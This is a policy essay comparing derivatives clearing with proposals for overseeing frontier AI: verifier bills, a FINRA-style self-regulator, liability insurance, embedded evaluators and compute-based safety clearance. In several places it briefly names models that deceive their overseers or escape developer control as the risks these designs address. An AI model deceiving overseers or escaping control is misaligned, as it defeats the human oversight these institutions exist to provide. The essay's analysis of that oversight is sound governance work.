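If every large rental contract went through one clearing house, its books would show who had rented how many chips from whom, for how long and at what price. A regulator could add up one developer's commitments across all its providers and estimate who would lose money if the developer failed. This would address part of the Bank of England's concern about opaque financing. Compulsory reporting to a central database, which the G20 demanded separately for derivatives, could produce much of the same information without anyone guaranteeing the contracts.

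A regulator could also use the records to estimate roughly how much training a developer could do. At 34 per cent of their peak speed, the 10,000 H100s in the example perform about 1.07 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, slightly more than California's threshold for a frontier model. The regulator could see from the contract that the developer might exceed the threshold, and could add contracts together if the developer had split its capacity among several providers.

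But the contract would not show whether the developer used the chips for training or to answer customers' questions, and the clearing house, unlike the provider, could not measure power use or network traffic. Capacity that developers build for themselves would not appear in the records. Futures would reveal less than rental contracts, because a hedge fund can hold thousands of them without access to any chips.

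A clearing house could clear the contract without knowing whether the model was safe. The CFTC asked many questions, including about money laundering, retail investors and the "geopolitically sensitive" nature of compute, but none about what customers do with the chips. A clearing house would care about a dangerous model only if the model threatened the developer's ability to pay. It could also lose money if a regulator stopped a training run, because a developer that cannot finish or sell its model may be unable to pay the rent it still owes.

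## Auditors, self-regulatory bodies and insurers for AI developers, 2025 and 2026

The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 would have a specialised private body, supervised by government, judge whether an AI model is safe. This job is separate from counting a customer's operations, which a compute provider can do, and from guaranteeing the customer's rent, which a clearing house could do. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require each of the largest AI developers to hire a licensed verifier, called an independent verification organisation (IVO). Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, prefers a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would make developers buy liability insurance, so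 that the insurer assesses the danger and pays for some of the damage if its assessment is wrong. The table compares the three designs.

| | Licensed verifier | Self-regulatory body | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it? | The developer, from the licensed firms | Nobody, because the law makes membership compulsory | The developer, from competing insurers |
| Who pays? | The developer | Compute providers, through a levy they pass on | The developer, through premiums |
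| What does it see? | Records, staff and systems it reasonably needs | Test results, and the developer's practices from training to release | Whatever it makes a condition of cover |
| Can it stop a run or release? | No, but it must report imminent danger | It can block a release, subject to appeal | It can refuse cover that the law requires |
| What does it lose if wrong? | Possibly its licence | Possibly a sanction from its supervisor | Money, up to the policy limit |

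### From regulatory markets to the FRONTIER Act

The idea of licensed verifiers comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who called it "regulatory markets". The government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators, and every developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. In 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version called "private governance", in which developers that joined a certified private body would get protection from lawsuits. If the body lost its certificate because of one member's safety lapse, all the members would lose their protection, which was supposed to stop firms from joining lax bodies. Thomas (2026) objects in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that this peer pressure would be weak in a body with only a few members.

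The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded verified developers from lawsuits, but it failed in 2026. Connecticut enacted a milder law that spring. According to Weil, the state can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) in a pilot scheme, and their certificates will help a company in court but won't fully protect it.

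The FRONTIER Act gives developers no such protection and makes verification compulsory for the largest. It covers models above 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California's 2025 law. (The draft of 22 July misprints the figure as "10✖26".) A developer's duties depend on its size, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers listed above it in the table.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main added duties |
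|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain an IVO for continuous assessment |

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms let a small company build a dangerous model cheaply, the department could not extend the IVO requirement to it.

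The yearly auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own plan. The IVO would decide whether the plan was good enough, and would have to consider models the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example because the model helped somebody make a weapon or escaped its developer's control.

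Suppose a model is likely to bring benefits worth $50 billion, and the worst accident would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000, since the expected loss is $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 1 in 100, since the expected loss is then $100 billion. Because such an accident has never happened, two honest IVOs could give estimates that differ by a factor of ten, and neither could prove the other wrong.

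On 23 July the House referred the bill to its energy and science committees, where it remained in September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### What an IVO could do, and what it would risk

An IVO could demand unredacted records, interviews with staff and access to systems. The developer could impose security rules to protect its secrets, but the IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report. The IVO would report at least every six months to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could not soften the report first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it would fix, and the IVO would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether those fixes were enough. If new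 information overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it.

None of this would stop the developer from training or releasing the model in the meantime. The bill therefore requires the developer to hire an intermediary but not to get its approval. A swap mandate is stricter, because a bank cannot lawfully keep a swap covered by the mandate unless a clearing house accepts it.

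Only the Secretary of Commerce could halt work on a model, and only on the ground of "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, without warning if there was no time to give one. A developer that asked for a hearing within ten days would get a decision within 30 days of its request. If the decision went against the developer, the Secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it on fresh findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for ten years.

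Developers have grounds to object that a court could review a provisional order only if they raised a constitutional claim. People who want safety clearance have the opposite complaint, that an imminent catastrophe would be hard to show during a training run because nobody may yet know what the model will be able to do.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for the executive branch to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out actions like those earlier in 2026, when, according to Thomas, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its model Fable 5, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations.

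An IVO that wrongly approved a model would lose much less than a clearing house that accepted a bad risk. The federal bill would make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries that result from the IVO's wilful misconduct. Nobody could sue the IVO for property damage, even if its misconduct was wilful. California's failed bill would have protected the developer instead.

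The practical case for the immunity is that few nonprofits that test frontier models would accept the work without some protection. METR, one such nonprofit, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic under the bill is about 14 times that amount.

A careless IVO mainly risks losing its licence. The department would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This rule gives IVOs a reason to record every doubt, but it might also lead them to write long lists of minor recommendations that protect them more than the public.

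The developer would choose its own IVO, which Weil thinks would undo much of the scheme. Before 2008, banks chose which credit-rating agencies graded the securities they issued, and the agencies competed by being lenient. Developers could likewise shop for a verifier. The bill bans financial ties between a developer and the auditor who does its yearly compliance audit, as well as fees that depend on the audit's result. It leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Commerce Department, which would have 180 days to write them. The bill also sets no minimum length for an IVO's engagement, so a developer could replace a strict IVO unless the regulations prevented it.

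The department could order extra assessments to check an IVO's work. But as Weil points out, it would need staff able to second-guess the verifiers, and governments are considering private verifiers partly because they lack such staff. Having the department assign IVOs to developers would probably ease this problem, since it would not need to judge every assessment to stop developers from picking friendly IVOs.

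### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

American brokerage firms must by law belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) to trade securities for customers, and more than 3,000 do. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The SEC supervises FINRA and must approve its rules. Industry fees fund FINRA's budget of about $1.3 billion.

Thomas began arguing for an AI version of mandatory clearing in April 2026, starting from the competition between developers. A company that tests its models for longer releases them later and loses customers, so each developer has a reason to cut corners even if all would prefer to slow down. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Rules binding every developer would remove the disadvantage of longer testing,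 and a statute could exempt developers from competition law when they agreed on safety standards.

Thomas's April design gave each member company a board seat and had developers pay the fees. By July Thomas had changed both. Members would elect the industry directors together, and independent directors would outnumber industry directors by two or three. A new independent director would need majority support from both groups, so neither could fill the board with allies. Compute providers would fund the SRO and pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI, so no single developer could threaten its budget. Thomas also dropped the plan to create an entirely new supervising agency. The supervisor would instead develop from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

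The SRO would cover any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Its staff would examine how the company chose data, trained the model and monitored it afterwards. A model would have to pass safety tests before the company could deploy it, even for internal use. In Thomas's example, a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk must undergo further tests. If those results are poor, the company has to add safeguards or withhold the model. A company could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

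This is safety clearance for deployment. The SRO could inspect training and make rules for it, but Thomas does not describe a permission that developers must get before starting a run.

Industry and government figures backed similar ideas. In June, Google proposed a FINRA-style body called a "FARO". On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision and wanted it working by the end of the year. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling the model in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop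 the plan. Thomas doubts that the SEC is the right supervisor, because it knows how to oversee an SRO but could not evaluate a cyberattack or a biological threat.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept the basic idea, but in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, they worry that a board with a nominal majority of independent directors may drift towards the industry as those directors acquire interests of their own. They also note that FINRA has never produced a finding that was a national security secret. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. This fear is realistic even for existing evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models, though it believes no sensitive information was exposed.

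The most awkward objection that Nguyen and colleagues address is that nobody yet knows how to measure the safety of a frontier model reliably. Models soon reach the top scores on the tests, and a certificate may be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. They would therefore certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, and acknowledge that early findings were provisional. Only money from outside the industry would fund the writing of standards, while developers would pay for shared testing equipment. Developers would commit to funding and access together for several years at a time, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

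The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects on constitutional grounds that American courts let private bodies help regulate only if public officials keep the final say. If an AI SRO could keep a company's product off the market, courts would probably require government review first. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, an appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. Each such safeguard slows the SRO, and speed is one of the main reasons for having one.

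The securities industry has already tried self-regulation under government oversight. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door and hoping never to use it. Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, after self-regulation had proved inadequate, and the SEC has controlled the self-regulatory bodies more closely since then.

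Cato proposes chartering several smaller bodies. One for cyber risks might report to the federal cybersecurity agency and another for biological risks to the health department, with CAISI setting a minimum standard for all of them. The government would still decide whether to punish a company or block a model. Separate bodies would put biologists in charge of biological risks, but the most capable models pose several kinds of risk at once. No single body would clearly be responsible for a model that deceives its developer and escapes control.

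Thomas accepts that an SRO could become too friendly to its members and relies on the supervisor to prevent this. The supervisor could ask the SRO for a rule by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. It could also act directly against a developer. The members would have some reason to enforce rules on one another, because each wants its rivals inspected, but less reason to support a rule that was costly for all of them. Clearing members may have to cover losses when another member defaults, whereas members of the SRO would not have to pay when another member's model did harm.

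### Insurers that pay when they are wrong

Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, starts from the same weakness and concludes that the verifier should have its own money at risk. The law would require a developer to carry liability insurance. The insurer could employ the same specialists as an IVO or hire an independent evaluator, but it would pay claims if they underestimated the danger and lose the customer to a competitor if it overestimated the danger.

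The best historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who wanted honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks this still works because people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they look for the mark. A company that buys an AI service may have no connection to the victims of a cyberattack by the same model, so it has less reason to insist on a strict test.

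Insurers would write one-year policies covering the whole company. A new frontier training run, or a decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), would trigger a fresh assessment. An insurer could stop the run by refusing to cover it, unless another insurer took the risk. Weil's design goes further here than the FRONTIER Act or Thomas's SRO, which both let a company begin training without anybody's approval.

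The difficulty is the most extreme losses. Suppose a policy pays at most $5 billion, and compare two dangers with invented probabilities.

| Yearly chance | Damage | Expected damage | Expected cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $5 million |

The insurer's premium reflects all of the expected damage from the smaller danger, but only half of 1 per cent of the expected damage from the larger one. Eliminating the larger danger would save a developer about $5 million a year in premiums, while eliminating the smaller one would save four times as much. Developers guided only by premiums would therefore work on the smaller danger first.

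Weil concedes that no private insurer could pay for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Weil would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of dangers that premiums do not reflect. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe the developer nearly caused. Weil adds that many precautions reduce both small and large losses. For example, better containment would have helped in the July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and would also help against a model trying to escape control.

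For losses beyond the policy limit, Weil suggests making all frontier developers pay a share of any catastrophe that one of them causes. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does this for American nuclear power. After a serious accident at one reactor, the operators of all the others must contribute. If ten AI developers each owed up to $5 billion, they would add up to $50 billion to the money available for victims, or 5 per cent of a $1 trillion loss.

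Of these proposals, this one comes closest to the default fund of a clearing house. However, clearing members pay into the fund beforehand, whereas AI developers would pay after the catastrophe, when frightened investors and new restrictions might have made them all much poorer. The effect on developers' behaviour is also uncertain. Weil expects shared liability to give each company a reason to want its rivals to be careful. Yadav expected the opposite in clearing houses, and the default at Nasdaq Clearing fits that view. There are fewer AI developers than clearing members, so each would bear a larger share and might watch the others more closely. But they could do little about their suspicions unless someone had a right to inspect a rival's laboratory.

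Thomas doubts that insurers can do the job. Private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. Insurers also failed for decades to improve their customers' cybersecurity, because the data were secret and soon out of date. Their recent success came mainly from requiring well-known practices such as installing updates. Weil replies that insurers have often priced risks with no loss history, such as satellite launches, and can charge more when a developer's systems are hard to assess. Charging more would reward openness, but Weil does not show that the price would be roughly right.

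Weil also expects the government to need little knowledge of AI, because it would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. That seems optimistic, because checking solvency requires estimating how many of an insurer's customers one faulty model could harm on the same day. Even so, for accidents of ordinary size, Weil's insurer has a better reason to be accurate than an IVO that its client can replace and victims cannot sue.

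### What developers had accepted by December 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, each company should have four layers of control:

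- technical controls on its models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports

The accord created no legal duty or penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". According to the accord's text, Congress or regulators may eventually turn the measures into law.

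The original accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to hold the first board review by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the auditor has not examined anything. The G20 had the FSB report on who kept its pledge on derivatives, even though that pledge was non-binding.

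Some developers had already let outsiders test their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how independent teams have tested early versions of the company's models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they examined, among other things, whether the model could deceive its overseers or help attack computer systems. Each test covers one release, and the company decides what the outside teams may test.

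METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies instead of individual releases. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies decided which confidential information METR could publish, so readers had to trust METR that the omitted information did not change its conclusions.

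By autumn, evaluators were working inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees', and likened them to the examiners that supervisors place in large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

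The comparison with bank examiners is fair on access. An evaluator who works alongside the engineers can notice that a safety test was hurried or that a model is already in use, which an outside tester would miss. But a bank examiner works for a government agency that can fine the bank or restrict its business, while METR's staff work at Anthropic by invitation and can publish what they find. A public warning from them would embarrass the company, perhaps more than a fine would, but it would not stop a training run.

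In November Amodei called for a law that would let the government block risky training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines the law, which would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. A developer that had built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

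Unlike the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, the waiting period would apply automatically, without anyone having to show that a catastrophe was imminent. It would give evaluators time to study a model before it influenced its successor. If a developer produced a much stronger model every nine months, a 90-day wait would lengthen that cycle by a third at most. The real delay would be shorter, since people and older models could keep working on the next model during the wait.

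David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is natural when a leading company asks for rules that its smaller rivals may find harder to meet. But the waiting period would mainly delay whichever company had just made the biggest advance, which could well be Anthropic.

A rule about internal use would be harder to enforce than one about releases. Outsiders can see when a company puts a model on sale, but not when its engineers first use it to help design the next one. A compute provider would not normally know either. Embedded evaluators might, if the law or their agreement gave them access to records of the company's internal use.

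## What a clearing mandate for AI training and deployment would require

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal to send AI training runs or model releases through a central counterparty. The closest use of the idea is for something much smaller, the jobs that companies give to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). In the main example in *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a company pays a coding agent $1,500 to fix a fault in its payment software, and the agent's side posts $500 as collateral. The agent fixes the fault but adds an outside software package that the contract forbids. Several automatic checks and a human reviewer examine the work, and the rules exclude any check that relied on the agent's own account of it. The agent's side gets $1,300, the other $200 goes towards removing the package, and the collateral stays locked for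 a 24-hour appeal period.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, who work for Evolutionairy AI, compare this collateral to a clearing house's margin. They leave the fund that would absorb larger losses to other institutions. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a similar standard for escrow, collateral and claims on agents' work. Such schemes suit jobs with a fixed fee and a written specification. A frontier training run has no customer who can judge whether the work met a contract, and the people it might harm aren't party to one.

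*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from the bank capital rules that followed the 2008 crisis rather than from clearing. The "clearinghouse" it proposes is a government desk that receives reports of dangerous capabilities and passes them to specialists.

The three designs below draw on published proposals, none of them for a clearing mandate. In one, an intermediary resells computing capacity on conditions. In another, it grants safety clearance. In the third, it grants clearance and also pays for part of the damage if it judges wrongly.

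### A reseller of computing capacity

In the earlier example, a 90-day run on 38,000 H100s costs about $164 million at $2 per chip-hour. If a law let providers supply that much capacity only to a licensed reseller, the provider would sell the 82 million chip-hours to the reseller, which would resell them to the developer and charge a small fee. As with novation, there would be two contracts instead of one. The developer's contract could also include safety conditions, such as declaring the run in advance, letting outsiders test the model at set points, and stopping the run if the model failed.

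If the developer refuses a test on day 30, the reseller cuts off the chips and is left with 54.7 million chip-hours, for which it still owes the provider $109 million. If the next tenant pays only $1.60 an hour, the reseller loses about $22 million. Enforcing its own rules would therefore lose the reseller money unless the developer had posted a deposit at least that large, which would make the arrangement ordinary financial clearing of a rental contract.

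For a deployment, the reseller would supply the chips that run the finished model only if the model had passed agreed tests. This control would be weaker than the control over training, because serving a few customers takes far fewer chips. A thief who had copied the model could rent enough chips to run it without reaching any sensible threshold. If the developer published the model's weights, the reseller could cut off the developer but not everyone else who had downloaded them.

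Sastry and colleagues describe a much larger version, a "compute reserve". Governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices, then resell them or rent out time on them. The reserve might review the evidence every six months and, if AI seemed to be advancing too fast, fill only half of each order until the next review. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares such a reserve to a central bank, because it would adjust the world market's supply of computing power. The reserve would need a lot of capital, and its chips would lose value while it held them. If it kept back $20 billion of chips for six months and they lost 15 per cent of their value, the delay would cost $3 billion, minus any income from renting them out for harmless work.

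### A safety authority

A safety authority would decide whether a run could start, and providers could supply chips only to a developer with its approval. For the same 90-day run, the process might go like this:

1. The developer files a plan covering the size of the run, the abilities it expects the model to gain, its security and its tests.
2. Independent assessors examine the plan and question the developer.
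3. The authority refuses, asks for changes or issues an approval that names the data centre, the dates and the maximum number of operations.
4. The provider checks the approval before it supplies the chips, and cuts them off if the run exceeds the limit.
5. The developer submits test results at agreed points, and the authority can withdraw its approval.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines how such a mandate could be introduced gradually. Developers would first notify the government of planned runs. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that a run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power stations do, and eventually they might need approval. An approval requirement could also be built into the chips. Sastry and colleagues describe "multiparty control", in which chips would start a large job only after every required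 party had signed it cryptographically. They call this speculative and compare it to the locks that stop one person from arming a nuclear weapon.

Before a deployment, the authority would have independent evaluators test the finished model, and could then require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise proposes that the government be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. According to The Decoder, Amodei envisions inspections like those an aircraft must pass. An aircraft stays much the same after its inspection, but a developer can give a model new tools the following week, so the approval would have to lapse after any large change.

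An AI clearing authority would have a harder job than a derivatives regulator. The CFTC decided once that six classes of swap had to be cleared, and a clearing house could then accept each trade within seconds by checking the parties' collateral. The AI authority would have to judge every training run separately, because two runs of the same size can produce models with very different abilities.

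### A guarantor

A guarantor would approve runs in the same way, but would also pay part of the damage if it judged wrongly. Before a run, the developer would contribute to a common fund, post a deposit and pay a fee that rose with the estimated risk.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a fee of this kind within a government programme. Developers above a compute threshold would have to pay for each training run, and the government would cover their liability for a disaster. Since no market prices that liability, experts, including some who work for the developers, would estimate the risk in surveys. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward honest and careful answers.

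*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes something closer to the common fund, modeled on the American state associations that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. If a developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the other developers would cover the rest, and riskier companies would owe larger shares.

After a deployment, the deposit would have to change as the model spread. Mehta suggests a measure of how much harm a misaligned model could do:

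risk score = training compute × autonomy × reach,

where autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, with autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.1, scores 5 × 10²⁴. If the developer connects it to many more companies and its reach rises to 0.4, the score quadruples. Mehta designed the score for models that developers use internally, and would use it to decide how much testing and isolation they need. A guarantor could use it to raise a deposit from, say, $1 billion to $4 billion. Every number in the formula is an estimate, though, and the developer would have a reason to argue for lower ones.

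### Testing the designs against the conditions for clearing

Swaps are easy to clear because they meet several conditions fairly well. The three designs meet fewer of them.

| Condition | Interest rate swap | Reseller | Safety authority | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard unit | Yes | Partly, as chip-hours differ | No | No |
| Daily price | Yes | For short rentals | No | No, only expert estimates |
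| Something to sell after a failure | The swap | Unused chips | Nothing | Nothing |
| Losses in money | Yes | Yes | Pays none | Only partly |
| Losses bounded in advance | Usually, for five days | Yes, by the rent owed | Pays none | No |
| Losses independent across members | Not in a crisis | No, as rents fall together | Pays none | No, if models share flaws |

A swap's currency, dates and rates describe it almost completely. The CFTC doubted that even a chip-hour was that uniform. Counting operations instead would require deciding which ones to include. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include the computing that produced artificial training data, or work that the developer had to repeat after a run failed. Suppose the main run takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the repeated work 1.5 × 10²⁵ and the artificial data 10²⁵.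 The model would then cross a threshold of 10²⁶ only if both the repeated work and the artificial data counted, bringing the total to 10.5 × 10²⁵.

Counting training operations can also miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They would regulate companies based on a measure such as yearly spending on AI research. That is a sensible way to choose which companies to supervise, but it doesn't define what a clearing house would clear.

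Pricing is harder still because, as Mehta notes, no market continuously reprices the risk that an AI developer creates. If the experts on a panel put the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident at anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the fair annual premium could be anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion. LCH can check its margin model against ten years of interest rates, but the panel has no record of such accidents to check its estimates against.

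Catastrophe bonds might supply a rough price for extreme AI risk. Their buyers earn extra interest, and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for frontier AI because ordinary insurance cannot cover the most extreme risks. If buyers who stood to lose everything demanded 3 percentage points more interest than on safe debt, they would be estimating the yearly chance of the disaster at no more than about 3 per cent. Unlike an annual survey, this price could change whenever news arrived. But investors would have no more accident history to work from than the experts, and the price would cover only the disasters named in the contract.

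After a default, a clearing house sells the failed member's swaps to whoever offers the best terms. The reseller could sell unused chips the same way. The guarantor would have nothing comparable to sell, because no contract offsets the damage from a stolen model that criminals are already using. If a developer went bankrupt, another company could buy its models and hire its staff. Friedman warns that the buyer might be a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor. The public may well prefer that nobody buys a dangerous, half-trained model.

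The guarantor's losses also have no natural limit. Friedman compares a possible AI disaster with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and with the far costlier COVID-19 pandemic. Some of the harm would be deaths, for which no payment can fully compensate.

Several developers could also cause losses together. Mehta lists things their models may have in common, including training data, cloud providers, software tools and safety tests. If each of five developers has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, and the chances are independent, two or more of them will cause one in the same year about once in 1,000 years. If half of each developer's risk instead comes from a flaw that all five share, all five will cause one together about once in 200 years. Banks also get into trouble together, so clearing houses have a milder form of this problem.

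### A common fund and a $100 billion accident

Suppose each of five developers pays $4 billion into the guarantor's fund and posts another $10 billion as a deposit on its own models. The guarantor adds $1 billion. One developer's model then does $100 billion of damage, and the guarantor pays claims in the order that clearing houses use.

| Source of money | Paid | Damage still uncovered |
|---|---|---|
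| Deposit of the developer at fault | $10bn | $90bn |
| Its contribution to the fund | $4bn | $86bn |
| The guarantor's capital | $1bn | $85bn |
| The other four developers' contributions | $16bn | $69bn |

The victims or taxpayers bear the last $69 billion, unless the developer at fault has other assets. If the guarantor could collect the other four developers' contributions a second time, as LCH can, $53 billion would remain. To cover the full $69 billion, each of the four would have to pay $17.25 billion on top of the $4 billion it had already lost.

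The fund would cover a $20 billion accident in full. The developer at fault would pay $14 billion, the guarantor $1 billion and the other four developers $5 billion between them. But the five developers would have $70 billion tied up, which would cost them $3.5 billion a year if the money could have earned 5 per cent elsewhere. The guarantor could spend only $30 billion of it on any one developer's accident, because the other deposits back other models.

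A swap default of the same apparent size would be much less serious. Lehman's cleared portfolio had a notional value of $9 trillion, and a fraction of the collateral Lehman had posted was enough to close it out. The clearing house had to cover only the change in prices until it had hedged and sold the swaps, after which the loss stopped growing. Compensating the victims of an AI accident, however, would not stop a model that was still doing damage.

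A swap also produces a gain to match every loss. If a clearing house runs out of money, it can cut what it pays the parties who gained, as LCH's rules allow. An AI accident creates no matching gain, so if the guarantor ran out of money, it could only pay the victims less.

The guarantor's own $1 billion might not make it careful enough either. Suppose it earns $50 million for approving a run that it believes has a 1 per cent chance of causing the $100 billion accident. Its expected loss is $10 million, 1 per cent of its $1 billion, so the approval is profitable even though the expected damage to everyone is $1 billion. A regulator would still have to check its decisions, or its owners would have to put far more of their own money at risk.

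Friedman partly answers the opposite worry, that a shared fund would make developers careless. The company at fault would normally have to spend all its own money before the others paid anything, and the others could treat their payments as loans to it. Friedman allows for exceptions, because the company that caused an accident might also be best able to contain it.

### What could carry over from the derivatives mandate

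Much of the derivatives mandate concerned who had to comply and when, and that part does not depend on having a price or an auction.

AI developers have lacked anything as clear as the CFTC's list of covered swaps. In July 2026, when the White House was close to finishing a voluntary review of models before release, companies still did not know what would count as a frontier model or whether the review was really voluntary, according to Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. A list for AI could name activities as well as models, for example:

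- starting a training run above a set size
- releasing a model to the public or publishing its weights
- using a new model to help design its successor

The mandate could apply only to large firms, to spare small ones. Anthropic's framework, as The Decoder describes it, combines a threshold of 10²⁵ operations with a financial test, such as more than $500 million of AI revenue. The regulator should write the list of what must be cleared, since an intermediary would be tempted to include whatever earned it fees. The mandate would also need an anti-evasion rule like the CFTC's, because developers can split or relabel a training run.

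Phasing in the requirements should also work for AI. According to the World Federation of Exchanges' *Reflections on Central Clearing*, the G20 leaders spoke only of credit derivatives in London in April 2009 and made their broader pledge later, in Pittsburgh. Governments could require developers to report large training runs almost at once, since this takes little more than a form. Outside assessment could follow for the largest developers, with compulsory approval coming only after the assessors had shown that they could tell safe plans from dangerous ones.

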